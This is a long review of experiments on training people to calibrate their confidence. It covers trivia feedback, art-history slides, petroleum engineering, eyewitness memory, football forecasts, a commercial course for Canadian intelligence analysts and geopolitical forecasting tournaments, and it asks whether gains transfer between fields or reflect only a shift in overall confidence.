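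The sensitivity ratios give nearly the same results. The untrained people were 5.7 points overconfident with 68% of answers right. For each further point of accuracy, their confidence should rise by only .37 points, so their overconfidence should fall by .63 points. It should reach zero at about 77% right. The trained people were 2.9 points underconfident, and their overconfidence changes by .70 points for each point of accuracy. Their confidence would match their accuracy on a test about 4 points harder, with 64% right. The researchers were 6.8 points underconfident, and their overconfidence changes by .40 points for each point of accuracy. They would need a test about 17 points harder, with 58% right, on which many people would be close to guessing.

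The trained people had scored 67% in the last round of their training and 68% on the new test. Both figures were near their best level. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff concluded that the trained group might not have been better at all, only lucky to get a test about as hard as its training. The same straight lines can be used to estimate how each group would do on harder and easier tests:

| Group | Best difficulty | Overconfidence with 60% right | Overconfidence with 80% right |
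|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 78% | +11 points | −1 point |
| Trained | 63% | +2 points | −12 points |
| Researchers | 58% | −1 point | −9 points |

These figures are projections that assume a straight-line relationship. If they are about right, the trained people would do much better than the untrained people on the harder test and much worse on the easier one. The same habit would therefore lead an experimenter who used only the harder test to report that the training transferred, and one who used only the easier test to report that it did harm.

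This may also explain the mixed transfer in the first two experiments. Training should help on tasks about as hard as those used in the training, and help little or not at all on easier ones. If the answer to a question can't be checked, nobody can tell which column of the table applies to it.

### Could other training do better?

A method that changes how people think about a question might do more than feedback, if feedback mainly changes the numbers they give. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) suspected that people look for evidence for the answer they have chosen and disregard evidence against it. In their first experiment, participants listed reasons for and against both possible answers before choosing one and stating their confidence.

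Perceptronics' review found that the most effective change to the task for reducing overconfidence was having people say why their preferred answer might be wrong. Warning them about overconfidence did not work. People can look for counterarguments in any subject, so this habit is more likely to transfer between fields than a rule about using lower numbers. But in a later experiment in the same project, people who gave reasons for and against their answers did no better than others. When the 500-question test came out, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff wrote that no one had yet managed to make people more sensitive to difficulty, by this or any other method.

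Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) later asked, in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, when a judge with consistent beliefs should expect to be calibrated, and concluded that efforts to train people for it "may be misplaced". The problem arises when the questions depend on one another and judges don't learn the outcomes as they go. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 70% chance that a new design method is sound, and that 100 bridges built with it will all stand if it is and all fall if it isn't. Giving each bridge a 70% chance is reasonable, but the share that stands will be either 100% or zero. The engineer will look badly calibrated either way, and feedback from these bridges alone would wrongly indicate a bias. Almanac questions are much less connected, so a poor score on several hundred of them is better evidence of a real bias. Questions about an untested technology or an unfamiliar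 disease may share an assumption, as the bridges do.

### Teaching the subject instead

The Oregon training gave people information about their confidence but not about the subject. Lichtenstein and colleagues report that Stuart Oskamp compared calibration feedback with teaching about the subject in his 1962 study of personality-test profiles. He split the undergraduates into two matched groups and had them judge the same profiles again. Both groups became less overconfident. One group learned four simple rules for classifying the profiles and was told which of its answers were right for some of them. Its accuracy rose from 67% to 73%, while its confidence stayed at 78%. The other group received calibration feedback, and its confidence fell from 78% to 74% while its accuracy stayed at 68%.

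Teaching had a different effect in Stone and Opel's experiment with slides of artworks. Students judged 100 slides before training and 100 afterwards, half of them easy and half hard. One group heard a 30-minute lecture on art history. Students in the feedback group each saw a graph of their own calibration and discussed it with an experimenter for a few minutes. A third group received neither.

| Group and slides | Share right, before and after | Average confidence, before and after | Overconfidence in points, before and after |
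|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback, hard | 56%, 58% | 75%, 69% | 19, 11 |
| Feedback, easy | 73%, 75% | 77%, 72% | 4, −2 |
| Lecture, hard | 57%, 71% | 75%, 90% | 18, 18 |
| Lecture, easy | 74%, 81% | 78%, 92% | 4, 11 |
| Neither, hard | 58%, 60% | 77%, 77% | 19, 17 |
| Neither, easy | 75%, 79% | 80%, 82% | 5, 2 |

The lecture raised confidence by about 15 points on both sets of slides. Accuracy rose by almost as much on the hard slides but by only 7 points on the easy ones, so overconfidence increased there. The students could tell that they had learned something but not which slides it helped them with. Fischhoff and Slovic (1978), in *A Little Learning*, had likewise linked overconfidence to slight familiarity with a task, which gives people untested ideas about how it works.

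Stone and Opel suggest that their lecture made the subject look simpler than it was. It listed the features of each period in rather absolute terms, and students may have expected to recognize almost every slide once they knew these features. Oskamp's students, by contrast, learned how many answers they had got right and could see that they still made many mistakes when using the rules, which may be why their confidence did not rise.

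Performance feedback lowered confidence by 6 points on the hard slides and 4 on the easy ones, a nearly uniform shift. The experimenter had advised students to avoid extreme answers where appropriate, and afterwards they rarely said 0% or 100%. Most of their answers were between 30% and 70%. The sensitivity ratio, calculated from the group averages, rose from about .1 to .2 with feedback, but rose by a similar amount in the untrained group. Twenty years after the Oregon experiments, with different questions and only one round of feedback, training again reduced overconfidence with no clear gain in sensitivity.

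To explain why the two kinds of training have separate effects, Stone and Opel suggest that people may first form a judgement and then translate it into a number. Knowledge of the subject would improve the first step, and calibration training the second. On this view, calibration training should transfer well, because people translate their judgements into numbers in every field, but knowledge of art history should not help anyone judge a medical case.

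But learning to turn a feeling of certainty into a more accurate probability helps in a new field only if people with that feeling are right about as often there. The Oregon follow-up suggests that they often aren't. When people in any of the three groups said 50% on easy questions, they were right about 60% of the time. Someone who learns from hard questions to say 65% when they feel "fairly sure" will be underconfident in a field where they are right 85% of the time when they feel that way.

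Studying a new field could also undo the benefit. A student from the feedback group who went on to study medicine might gain confidence faster than accuracy, as students who heard the lecture did on the easy slides. They would then need new calibration feedback, which requires medical cases with known outcomes. Stone and Opel tested their students only on art, so they could not observe this directly. Later researchers trained people on general-knowledge questions and then tested them on questions from their own profession.

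## Trivia training tested on petroleum engineering, football and eyewitness memory

An oil company employs engineers and geoscientists in many specialties, and writing a calibration course for each specialty would take a lot of work. One course on general knowledge could serve them all if its benefits carried over to their work. *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains* (Babadimas, Boras and colleagues, 2019) tested this on 54 current and recent petroleum students at the University of Adelaide.

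### The Adelaide study

The students first gave 80% confidence ranges for the answers to 30 general-knowledge questions, such as how many countries the Nile crosses. The trained group then received a document by email with a graph of their calibration, a plot of their ranges against the true answers, a comparison with other participants, and advice to give wider ranges. Afterwards both groups answered 20 more general-knowledge questions and 20 on petroleum engineering, such as how many times stiffer a stiff sandstone is than coal.

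The trained group's ranges contained the true number 42% of the time before the feedback and about 60% afterwards, well short of 80%. On the petroleum questions, the group's ranges contained the true number 50% of the time. The control group, which had no feedback, had ranges that contained it around half the time on all three tests.

Whether these results show transfer depends on the comparison. Compared with its own first test, the trained group did 8 points better on petroleum (p = .023), nearly half of its 18-point gain on general knowledge. But it scored almost the same on petroleum as the control group (p = .871), which suggests that the training did not transfer.

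The comparisons give different results because the trained group started lower. The gap on the first test was not statistically significant (p = .359), but it was large enough to matter for a gain of only 8 points. If the trained students were more overconfident at the start, catching up with the control group was a real benefit. If they were unlucky with the first 30 questions, they might have reached 50% without training. The natural way to decide is to compare how much each group changed between the first test and the petroleum test. Babadimas and colleagues report that the groups' scores followed different patterns across the three tests (p = .003), but the gain on general knowledge alone could have produced that difference.

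The study was also too small to rule out substantial transfer, so the p-value of .871 on the petroleum test doesn't show that the training failed to transfer. On the second general-knowledge test, the trained group beat the control group by roughly 10 points, with a t-statistic of 2.2, which implies a standard error of about 4.5 points. If the petroleum comparison had the same standard error, the true effect of training on those scores could have been anywhere from 10 points of harm to 8 points of benefit.

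The researchers also didn't assign students to the groups at random. They divided them into two groups of 27 with similar scores on the first test. They then gave the trained group a four-question quiz on the feedback and moved two students who did badly to the control group, assuming that these two had not read the material. This left 25 trained students and 29 controls. Moving two people can't have changed the averages much, but it left only attentive students in the trained group. The researchers acknowledge that it might have been better to drop the two from the study. The groups also differed in experience: 72% of the control group had already taken a course that taught calibration, compared with 40% of the trained group. That may not have mattered, because students who had taken the course were no better calibrated than the others.

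The clearest finding is that the trained students did about 10 points worse on petroleum than on general knowledge (p = .001), while the control group found the tests about equally hard. This is surprising if the feedback only taught students to give wider ranges. The control group was about as overconfident on petroleum as on general knowledge, so wider ranges should have helped equally on both. The change of subject seems to have weakened even this simple lesson.

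### Did the students fail to see that the lesson applied?

Babadimas and colleagues suggest that the cause was recognition failure, in which people don't notice that something they have learned applies to a new problem. The idea comes from research on analogies. In Gick and Holyoak (1980), *Analogical Problem Solving*, people tried to work out how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays when any ray strong enough to do so would also destroy healthy tissue. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Some people had first read about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of troops along different roads.

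In Pedone's (2001) summary of these experiments, about 10% of people solved the medical problem without the story and about 30% after reading it. After a hint to use the story, roughly another 50% solved it. These people had understood the story well enough to use it but hadn't thought to do so.

Failure to recognise that the training applies is a less obvious explanation for the Adelaide result. A fortress and a tumour have little in common on the surface, but the petroleum test used the same 80% ranges as the general-knowledge tests, and students received the link to it straight after the feedback. Babadimas and colleagues also suggest that people may think differently about a subject they have studied. A student might remember the advice to give wider ranges but decide that it doesn't apply to questions about sandstone because they feel they know the subject.

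If recognition failure is the cause, two remedies should help. The first is practice on varied subjects. Gick and Holyoak found in later work that people who read two stories with the same solution could form a more general idea of it. According to Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), people who wrote better accounts of what the stories had in common were more likely to solve the new problem. Adams and Adams's 1961 calibration training was varied and transferred to some extent, but no group practised on only one task, so the experiment can't show whether the variety helped.

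The second remedy, which Babadimas and colleagues propose but did not test, is to tell people explicitly to apply the training to the new subject. The nearest large experiment is in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of national security officials. Before a survey on international affairs, a random subset of officials spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident and that almost all of them would have scored better with less certainty. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others, and 91% of the improvement came from lower certainty. Even the improved score was worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. The warning was about the same kind of questions as the survey, so the experiment shows that a brief reminder can lower confidence but doesn't test transfer between fields.

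### Eyewitness memory

An older experiment did give people a reminder as they began questions on a new subject. Bornstein and Zickafoose (1999), in *I Know I Know It, I Know I Saw It*, showed 96 students at Louisiana State University a roughly three-minute film clip and then gave them 50 general-knowledge questions. Two days later, the students answered 50 questions about the clip. Each question had four possible answers, and the students stated their confidence from 25% to 100%. The researchers had used pilot tests to make the two sets about equally hard.

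The "training" was one page at the front of the film questionnaire. One group read that they had been overconfident on the general-knowledge questions. Another read that most people tend to be overconfident, and that their own answers had not been scored. The third group read nothing about overconfidence.

| What the page said | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| You were overconfident | 54% | 2 points |
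| Most people are overconfident | 58% | 10 points |
| Nothing about overconfidence | 69% | 17 points |

Together, the two groups that read about overconfidence were overconfident by 6 points, compared with 17 for the third group. The personal message may have worked better than the general one, but the difference was only marginally significant. People could therefore become less confident about the film just by following the message, without learning anything from their own results, which amounts to a bias shift.

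The discrimination results support the same conclusion. Bornstein and Zickafoose measured discrimination with the gamma correlation, which is zero when confidence is unrelated to accuracy and 1 when every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, ignoring ties. Gamma averaged .42 on the film questions, and the messages had no detectable effect on it.

They also report no improvement in calibration, but this result is hard to interpret because it is unclear what their calibration score measures. They describe it as the calibration term of the Brier score, and it averaged .26 on the film questions. That would make the typical gap between confidence and accuracy about 51 points, though overconfidence averaged only 10. A full Brier score of .26 would be unremarkable. Half of the answers were right, with average confidence of 68% on the right answers and 52% on the wrong ones, which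 implies a full Brier score of at least .19. If the published figures are full Brier scores, they also depend on knowledge and discrimination, so the lack of change is weaker evidence that calibration stayed the same.

Bornstein and Zickafoose wanted to help courts judge testimony, which often can't be checked. A court could give a witness a general-knowledge quiz and measure how overconfident they are on it. In an earlier experiment with 117 students, the correlation between a person's overconfidence on general knowledge and on a live event they had witnessed was .34. In the film experiment it was .17, although the feedback may have weakened it by changing some people's confidence. The quiz would therefore explain about 12% or 3% of the differences in overconfidence between witnesses, and a court that used it to adjust testimony would often be wrong.

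### Football forecasts

In the Adelaide and Louisiana experiments, people answered the new questions soon after the training or the message. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2023) instead ran a forecasting tournament on American college football, in which 153 business students made 52 forecasts each over 11 weeks. The training was generic and took less than 30 minutes in an app, with no instructor.

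The more challenging version of the training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved calibration and Brier scores. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that generic training can generalize across fields. But because the effect was modest, they ask readers to treat the result only as a proof of concept and call for more research on how the app produces it.

They analysed the results with coarsened exact matching, a method Iacus, King and Porro set out in 2012. Researchers use matching when a simple comparison of two groups could mislead because the groups differ in other ways. Suppose students who follow football make better forecasts and are also more common in the trained group. Exact matching would compare trained and untrained students who watch the same number of games, but few students would match exactly. Researchers therefore first "coarsen" the number into a few categories,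 such as none, some and many, and do the same for any other relevant trait, such as grades.

Each combination of categories forms a cell. For example, students who watch many games and have high grades form one cell. The researcher drops any cell that contains only trained or only untrained students, since it allows no comparison. In the remaining cells, the untrained students are weighted so that their mix of traits matches that of the trained students. If a cell has four trained students and eight untrained ones, each untrained student counts half as much as a trained one. The estimated effect is the difference in average scores after this weighting.

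Matching can correct only for traits that the researchers measured. If more motivated students chose the harder training or took more care over it, and nobody measured motivation, the estimated effect of training would include the effect of motivation. Randomly assigning enough people would roughly balance unmeasured traits between the groups as well.

A single season is also a small sample of games. If a student's picks would win 70% of the time in the long run, the share that wins in 52 games will typically differ from 70% by about 6 points through luck alone. Students who forecast the same games share that luck, so adding more students would not remove it. In a season with many upsets, any group that had learned to state lower confidence would look better calibrated, so a modest gain could be partly luck.

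Larger experiments have since cast doubt on whether automatic feedback improves calibration even within one subject. *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (Martin and Mandel, 2025) reports two, with 610 and 871 people. Participants chose the more populous of two urban areas and stated their confidence. One group saw after each answer whether it was right. Another also received a score for each answer and, after each block of questions, learned how over- or underconfident they had been. The score came from a rule meant to be easy to learn from, an aim discussed in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (Greenberg, 2018). Neither group became better calibrated. In Adelaide, by contrast, people may have improved because they saw graphs of their errors and were directly advised to widen their ranges.

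### How strong is the evidence?

| Study | Training | New questions | How the groups were comparable | Effect on the new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babadimas and colleagues | Graphs of own results and advice | Petroleum engineering | Similar first-test scores, then two people moved | About half the gain, or none |
| Bornstein and Zickafoose | One page about overconfidence | A film clip seen two days earlier | Random assignment within matched sets of three | Overconfidence of 6 points instead of 17 |
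| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Under 30 minutes in an app | 52 football forecasts | Statistical matching | Modest improvement |

The eyewitness study gives the best evidence that its treatment caused the change, because Bornstein and Zickafoose assigned people at random. But they delivered the message together with the new questions, so nobody had to remember the lesson or notice that it applied. The Adelaide students had to do both, and they transferred at most half the benefit. We would expect this difference if training fails to transfer because people don't recognize that it applies, though the studies also differed in subject, answer format and much else. A direct test would train everyone the same way, then remind a randomly chosen half to use the training on the new subject.

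Of the three studies, the football study comes closest to how people would use such training, since its forecasts were real and continued for weeks, but its estimate is the least certain. Only the Adelaide study compares the gain on new questions with the gain in the training field, which is needed to calculate what share of the benefit transferred.

In all three studies, people were overconfident in the new field, so lowering their confidence or widening their ranges would have helped. The results therefore can't show whether training taught a general calibration skill or just made people less confident.

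### Training that raised confidence

A longer experiment shows that a bias shift in the opposite direction can also look like transfer. In *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues (2019) had 61 people judge which of two images was brighter and rate their confidence from 1 to 4. Over eight sessions, a randomly chosen group earned points for confidence that matched their accuracy, while the others earned points for performance on the task. The first group's calibration improved by a similar amount on the brightness task and on a memory task they had not trained on.

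The scoring treated a rating of 1 as a 0% chance of being right, 2 as 33%, 3 as 67% and 4 as 100%. The computer adjusted the difficulty of most tasks so that people got about 75% right. Someone who always chose 2 would therefore average 0.64 points per answer, and someone who always chose 3 would average 0.81. Because accuracy was about the same on the brightness and memory tasks, simply giving higher ratings would raise the calibration score on both. The trained group's confidence did rise in the first training session.

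Carpenter and colleagues recognized this problem and also measured discrimination, using a method that adjusts for how well people do the task. Discrimination improved on the brightness task, and their simulations suggested that higher confidence alone would not have caused this. The evidence was too weak to show whether the gain carried over to memory.

Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2022), in *Metacognitive Improvement*, questioned even the gain on the brightness task. They found that discrimination had jumped between the first test and the first training session, when the rewards and the new meaning of the scale were introduced, and then showed no clear further gain. When they repeated the training with 18 people and kept the rewards and the scale the same throughout, discrimination did not improve. The group was small, and they compared it with the original control group instead of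 recruiting a new one. Still, if eight sessions of feedback don't reliably improve discrimination on the practised task, there may be no such improvement to transfer.

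## Intelligence analysts before and after a commercial calibration course

Kelly and Mandel tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a commercial calibration course, using two kinds of question. They expected the analysts to be overconfident at first, but on one kind the analysts were underconfident. By accident, then, they had run a test in which lower confidence could worsen calibration as well as improve it.

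The analysts had worked in intelligence for five years on average, and none reported having taken the course before. One of their employers had already used the course and wanted to know whether it worked. The Canadian government bought the licences at the regular price, and neither researcher had ties to the seller.

### What the course teaches

Hubbard Decision Research, founded by the consultant Douglas Hubbard, sells the course online as Calibrated Probability Assessments. It takes three to four hours and includes six video modules and six tests, with 100 general-knowledge questions in each of two formats. In one format, trainees mark a statement true or false and say how confident they are, from 50% to 100%. In the other, they give a range they are 90% confident contains a number, such as the year of Shakespeare's birth. After each test, they see the right answers and how their confidence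 compared with their accuracy.

The course also teaches a technique called the equivalent bet. An analyst who says they are 80% sure of an answer imagines choosing between two ways to win $1,000, either by being right or by spinning a wheel that has an 80% chance of winning. An analyst who prefers the wheel is less than 80% sure and should lower the number, while one who prefers to bet on the answer should raise it. The analyst adjusts the number until both options seem equally good. For a 90% range, trainees test each end separately at 95%, which leaves a 5% chance that the true number is below the range and a 5% chance that it is above it. Hubbard says in *Measuring everything that matters* (2024), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview, that pretending to bet works almost as well as betting real money.

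The equivalent bet can raise or lower a person's stated confidence. But it only matches that number to how sure the person feels, so someone who feels sure of a wrong answer will still bet on it.

In the premortem exercise, trainees assume that their answer is wrong, think of plausible reasons why, and lower their confidence accordingly. The psychologist Gary Klein devised the technique for project managers, who imagine that their project has failed and explain why. For ranges, the course also tells trainees to start with an extremely wide range and then narrow it, because people who start with a narrow range rarely widen it enough.

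Kelly and Mandel point out that the course emphasises overconfidence much more than underconfidence. Trainees are told several times that they will probably be overconfident, especially at first, and the course's tables show two degrees of overconfidence but only one of underconfidence. Hubbard defended this emphasis in the interview. When asked whether people should argue both for and against their estimates, he replied that they already favour their own answer and that "what you need is skepticism".

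### The results

The analysts answered 20 true-or-false questions and 20 range questions about a week before the course, and a similar set afterwards, usually within a day or two. All the questions were about the populations of large urban areas, for example whether New York had more people than Tokyo, or how many people lived in Toronto. Kelly and Mandel matched the two true-or-false sets for difficulty using an earlier experiment, in which people got about 69% right on both. They matched the range questions by how familiar the places were.

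| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges that contained the true population (target 90%) | about 38% | about 74% |
| True-or-false answers right | 80% | 76% |
| Average confidence in those answers | about 70% | about 62% |
| Underconfidence on true-or-false questions | about 10 points | about 14 points |

The figures marked "about" are estimates that follow from the published averages and test statistics.

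Kelly and Mandel measured bias and miscalibration. Bias is overconfidence, which for ranges means 90% minus the share that contained the true number. Miscalibration is the size of each person's gap in either direction. On the ranges, miscalibration fell sharply (d = 1.05, meaning that the average change was slightly larger than the standard deviation of individual changes). On the true-or-false questions, the analysts became more underconfident (d = 0.37, p = .003). Their miscalibration there also grew, but not significantly (d = 0.22, p = .076). Some analysts had probably been overconfident before the course, so lower confidence would have improved their calibration.

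Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly lowered the analysts' confidence and did not make them better at judging their own knowledge. If it had, the analysts should have given wider ranges and become more confident on the true-or-false questions. They note that the course would have looked highly effective if the study had used only the range questions, and harmful if it had used only the true-or-false questions.

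### How the same shift can help and harm

Suppose two judges both learn to subtract 15 points from their confidence.

| Judge | Share right | Confidence before | Gap before | Confidence after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 70% | 85% | 15 points too high | 70% | 0 |
| Underconfident | 80% | 70% | 10 points too low | 55% | 25 points too low |

The first judge is now perfectly calibrated on average, while the second judge's gap has grown from 10 points to 25. The calibration term of the Brier score squares these gaps, so it improves by 0.0225 for the first judge and worsens by 0.0525 for the second. In a group with equal numbers of each kind of judge, the training would make the average calibration term worse.

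Subtracting 15 points from a judge's confidence narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy only if the judge began more than 7.5 points overconfident. A downward shift helps only when it is less than twice the original overconfidence, so any shift makes calibration worse for someone who is already calibrated.

The two judges could also be one person answering two kinds of question. This is roughly what happened to the analysts, except that their ranges were still too narrow after the course and their confidence on the true-or-false questions fell by about 8 points rather than 15.

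*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* reports that when national security officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 57% of the time. Their questions were much harder than the Canadian analysts' questions. Although a course that lowers confidence made the analysts worse on their survey, it would probably have helped these officials judge whether statements were true.

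### Other explanations

The hard-easy effect may explain part of the analysts' initial underconfidence, since they got 80% of the true-or-false answers right. But the untrained people in Oregon would have been only about 1 point underconfident on a test that easy, so the analysts seem to have been unusually cautious. Their profession may be one reason. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) examined more than 1,500 real forecasts and found good calibration and discrimination, with the remaining errors mostly due to underconfidence. The answer format may also have contributed, because the confidence slider started at 50%.

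Difficulty doesn't explain why the analysts' underconfidence grew. They did slightly worse on the second set, and people are usually less underconfident on harder questions. If their confidence had followed their accuracy as weakly as it did for the untrained people in Oregon (a sensitivity ratio of .37), a 4-point drop in accuracy would have lowered their confidence by 1.5 points. Their underconfidence would then have shrunk from about 10 points to 7 or 8, but it rose to about 14.

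The difficulty of the course's own questions may have mattered more. A sample test in Hubbard's *How to Measure Anything* includes the statement "Mars is always farther away from Earth than Venus". It is false because the distances change as the planets orbit the Sun, but someone who remembers only the order of the planets could easily get it wrong. Juslin and colleagues found that people tend to be overconfident on questions picked for a quiz. Kelly and Mandel drew their pairs of cities from a United Nations list, which should produce fewer trick questions. Analysts who learned from trick questions to distrust themselves would then have been too cautious about the cities. This would still be a bias shift, but one caused by the choice of training questions as well as the course's advice. Kelly and Mandel suggest testing this by varying the difficulty of both the training and test questions.

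The lack of a control group is a more serious weakness. All 70 analysts took the course, so some of the change could have come from taking a second test. Retesting is unlikely to explain why the share of ranges containing the true number almost doubled. In Adelaide, that share stayed at around half on all three tests for students who received no feedback.

The change on the true-or-false questions was smaller, so it is easier to doubt. Still, repeated testing doesn't usually lower confidence. The untrained students in Stone and Opel's experiment were as confident on their second set of slides as on their first, or slightly more so. But the analysts may have given lower numbers because they knew the second test was meant to show what they had learned. Ruling this out would take a later test that the analysts did not connect with the training, which would also show whether the change lasted.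 A control group that took an unrelated course would not be enough.

Neither of Kelly and Mandel's measures captures discrimination, and the analysts could have improved at it even while becoming less confident overall. Kelly and Mandel have published their data, so others can check for this. The results show that the course failed to correct underconfidence, but they don't rule out every kind of improvement in self-knowledge.

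### Two formats and perhaps two habits

Kelly and Mandel also compared each analyst's change on the two formats. If the course had improved analysts' general ability to judge their own knowledge, those who gained most on one format should also have gained most on the other. The correlation was close to zero for both miscalibration (r = −.06) and bias (r = −.10). They take this as further support for a bias shift.

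But a single habit of lowering confidence should also have produced a correlation between the changes in bias, because the analysts who absorbed it most would have widened their ranges most and lowered their true-or-false confidence most. A correlation near zero is therefore as hard to explain by one general bias shift as by one general skill. It fits better with two separate habits, giving wider ranges and choosing lower percentages.

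The scores may also be too noisy for the correlation to reliably show even a strong link between the two formats. Someone who would get 80% of such questions right in the long run will often score 10 points higher or lower on a second test of 20 questions by luck alone. On the true-or-false questions, individual changes in bias had a standard deviation of only about 12 points, so luck could account for much of the difference between analysts.

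The analysts may have learned a real skill that works only for ranges. It would be useful, because people in many fields make their ranges too narrow. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) report that people's 90% ranges typically contain the true number about half the time. They asked information technology professionals and students in San Diego about both the technology industry and the university, and the experts were about as overconfident as the novices. Someone who learned the skill of choosing a suitable width for each question could use it in either field.

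The analysts' answers show little sign of such a skill. After the course, they rated how familiar they were with each place. They sensibly gave slightly narrower ranges for places they knew better (a correlation of −.11), but those ranges were also slightly less likely to contain the true population (−.14). They seem to have trusted their familiarity too much. There were no ratings from before the course, so there is no way to tell whether they had improved.

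Some analysts had also overcorrected. After the course, 20 of the 70 gave ranges that either all contained the true population or all missed it. Since the overall success rate was about 74%, most of these 20 had probably succeeded every time. If all 70 had been perfectly calibrated, only eight or nine would have had a perfect score by luck. The average improved greatly, but it combined analysts whose ranges were still much too narrow with analysts whose ranges had probably become too wide.

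The analysts had practised both formats, so the study is not a strict test of transfer between them. In a strict test, some people would train only on ranges and others only on true-or-false questions, and everyone would then answer both. Kelly and Mandel cite earlier work by Keren and by Solomon and colleagues in which calibration did not carry over easily from one kind of judgement to another. In their own study, they found that people can improve on one format and get worse on the other even after practising both, on questions that draw on the same knowledge. The tests also looked like the course exercises, so the analysts had little need to recognize that the lesson applied.

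Some changes of format matter less. The national security officials were overconfident whether they answered in percentages or, as some did, in words. Statements they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time. People use both words and percentages to rate how likely a given statement is, but to give a range they have to come up with the numbers themselves. Practice with percentages may therefore carry over to words more easily than to ranges, though the officials' survey did not test this.

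### The case for such courses

Hubbard argues for the training because most jobs lack feedback. Hubbard told Clearer Thinking that people can work for 30 years without ever writing down a probability and checking it against the outcome. By Hubbard's account, their 90% ranges contain the right answer less than half the time at the start of a course, which stuns them. In a few hours they get more feedback on their estimates than they may have had in their whole careers. They practise on trivia so that they can later estimate things like the length of a project or next quarter's revenue.

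The Canadian results support the first part of this argument. The analysts' ranges were about as poor as Hubbard describes, and a few hours of training made them much better.

Hubbard also says the firm has trained 2,000 to 3,000 people over 26 years, and that about 80% of them finish training "statistically indistinguishable from a bookie" at giving odds. These figures come from the firm's own records. The 80% figure also depends on how long the tests are, because a short test can't distinguish a good judge from a mediocre one. Suppose a trainee gives 20 ranges at 90% confidence and passes unless the score would be surprising for a calibrated person. The pass mark would be 16, since a calibrated person scores lower only about 4% of the time. Someone whose ranges contain the truth 75% of the time, about the analysts' average after the course, would pass 41% of the time. Combining several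 tests would make the standard stricter, but they would all use the same kind of trivia as the training.

Earlier, Hubbard described the effect of the workshops to the technology magazine Baseline: "They stop using 90% so much, but when they do, they're usually right." This would be an improvement for people who had been saying 90% too often. A bias shift would produce the same result, because people would now give 90% to answers they once gave 100%. The trained people in Oregon likewise said "100%" less often and were right more often when they did, without becoming more sensitive to difficulty.

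Hubbard's main evidence that the training improves real forecasts is an experiment from 1997. He trained 16 analysts at the research firm Giga Information Group, then gave them 20 predictions about the technology industry, such as that Intel would release a certain chip by 1 June. They marked each one true or false and stated their confidence. Sixteen chief information officers from client companies did the same without training. By Hubbard's account, the trained analysts were close to perfectly calibrated, and the untrained officers were very overconfident.

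This experiment tests what buyers of the course care about, since the questions were about the analysts' own field and nobody yet knew the answers. But Hubbard did not assign people to the groups at random. Giga's analysts made predictions for a living and the executives did not, so the analysts might have done better even without the training. Everyone also forecast the same 20 events, so a few surprises could have changed the results for a whole group. In the online discussion *Does calibrated probability assessment training work*, the person who asked about evidence for transfer from trivia to serious forecasts was not persuaded by Hubbard's. They objected that it did not come from a controlled trial and that the underlying data were not available.

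Even if the training caused the whole difference, it could have done so through a bias shift toward lower confidence. The executives' overconfidence suggests that their questions were hard enough for lower confidence to help. The Canadian analysts answered easier questions in the same true-or-false format, and lower confidence made their results worse. The two results are compatible if both groups learned to be more cautious.

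The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that applies research on behaviour, made a broader case for calibration training in 2025. It compared calibration to good form in weightlifting, which anyone can learn and which is the same at 5 kilograms as at 100. By this analogy, a person can be well calibrated in any field and at any level of difficulty. As evidence that training works, the team cited a review of 56 studies in which teaching people learning strategies moderately improved their calibration. It read Kelly and Mandel's study as a warning that training can overcorrect unless the trainer adapts it to the task and the person's starting bias.

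That is sensible advice, but it weakens the comparison with weightlifting. If the analysts had learned good form, it would also have raised their confidence where it was too low. Instead, a trainer would have to score them on similar questions with known answers, then tell them which way to adjust for each kind of question.

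## Geopolitical forecasting tournaments

Hubbard's trainees practise on trivia and then return to jobs where hardly anyone scores their estimates. Between 2011 and 2015, thousands of volunteers forecast world events for the Good Judgment Project, and researchers did score their forecasts. A randomly chosen part of the volunteers first took a short course on probability. The project, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania and the University of California, was one of five university groups competing in a contest to find better ways of forecasting. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research wing of the US intelligence community, ran the contest.

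According to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, each of the five groups IARPA funded could use whatever methods it liked, and the group with the best Brier score won. The Good Judgment Project recruited people through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs. After two years it was so far ahead that IARPA stopped funding the other four.

### How the project scored forecasts

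IARPA chose the questions, such as whether the United Nations would recognise a Palestinian state by 30 September 2011, or who would win Taiwan's presidential election. It avoided events it thought had less than a 10% or more than a 90% chance of happening. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts from the first three years. The average question stayed open for 114 days, and forecasters could change their probabilities whenever they liked.

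A forecast counted every day until the forecaster changed it or the question closed. Suppose someone gives an event a 60% chance for 50 days and a 90% chance for the next 50, and then it happens. On the 0-to-2 scale, the first forecast scores 0.32 a day and the second 0.02, for an average of 0.17. Someone who stayed at 60% would score 0.32. Forecasters could therefore do well both by making good first estimates and by following the news closely.

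Forecasters also chose which questions to answer, so they could have scored well by picking easy ones. To prevent this, the researchers compared each person's score on a question with the scores of others who answered it.

In the first year, the project randomly assigned people to training in probability, training in imagining scenarios, or no training. Some worked alone and others in teams. The project paid them for taking part, regardless of accuracy. Because both trained and untrained people saw their Brier scores, the experiment measured what training added to regular feedback.

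### What the training taught

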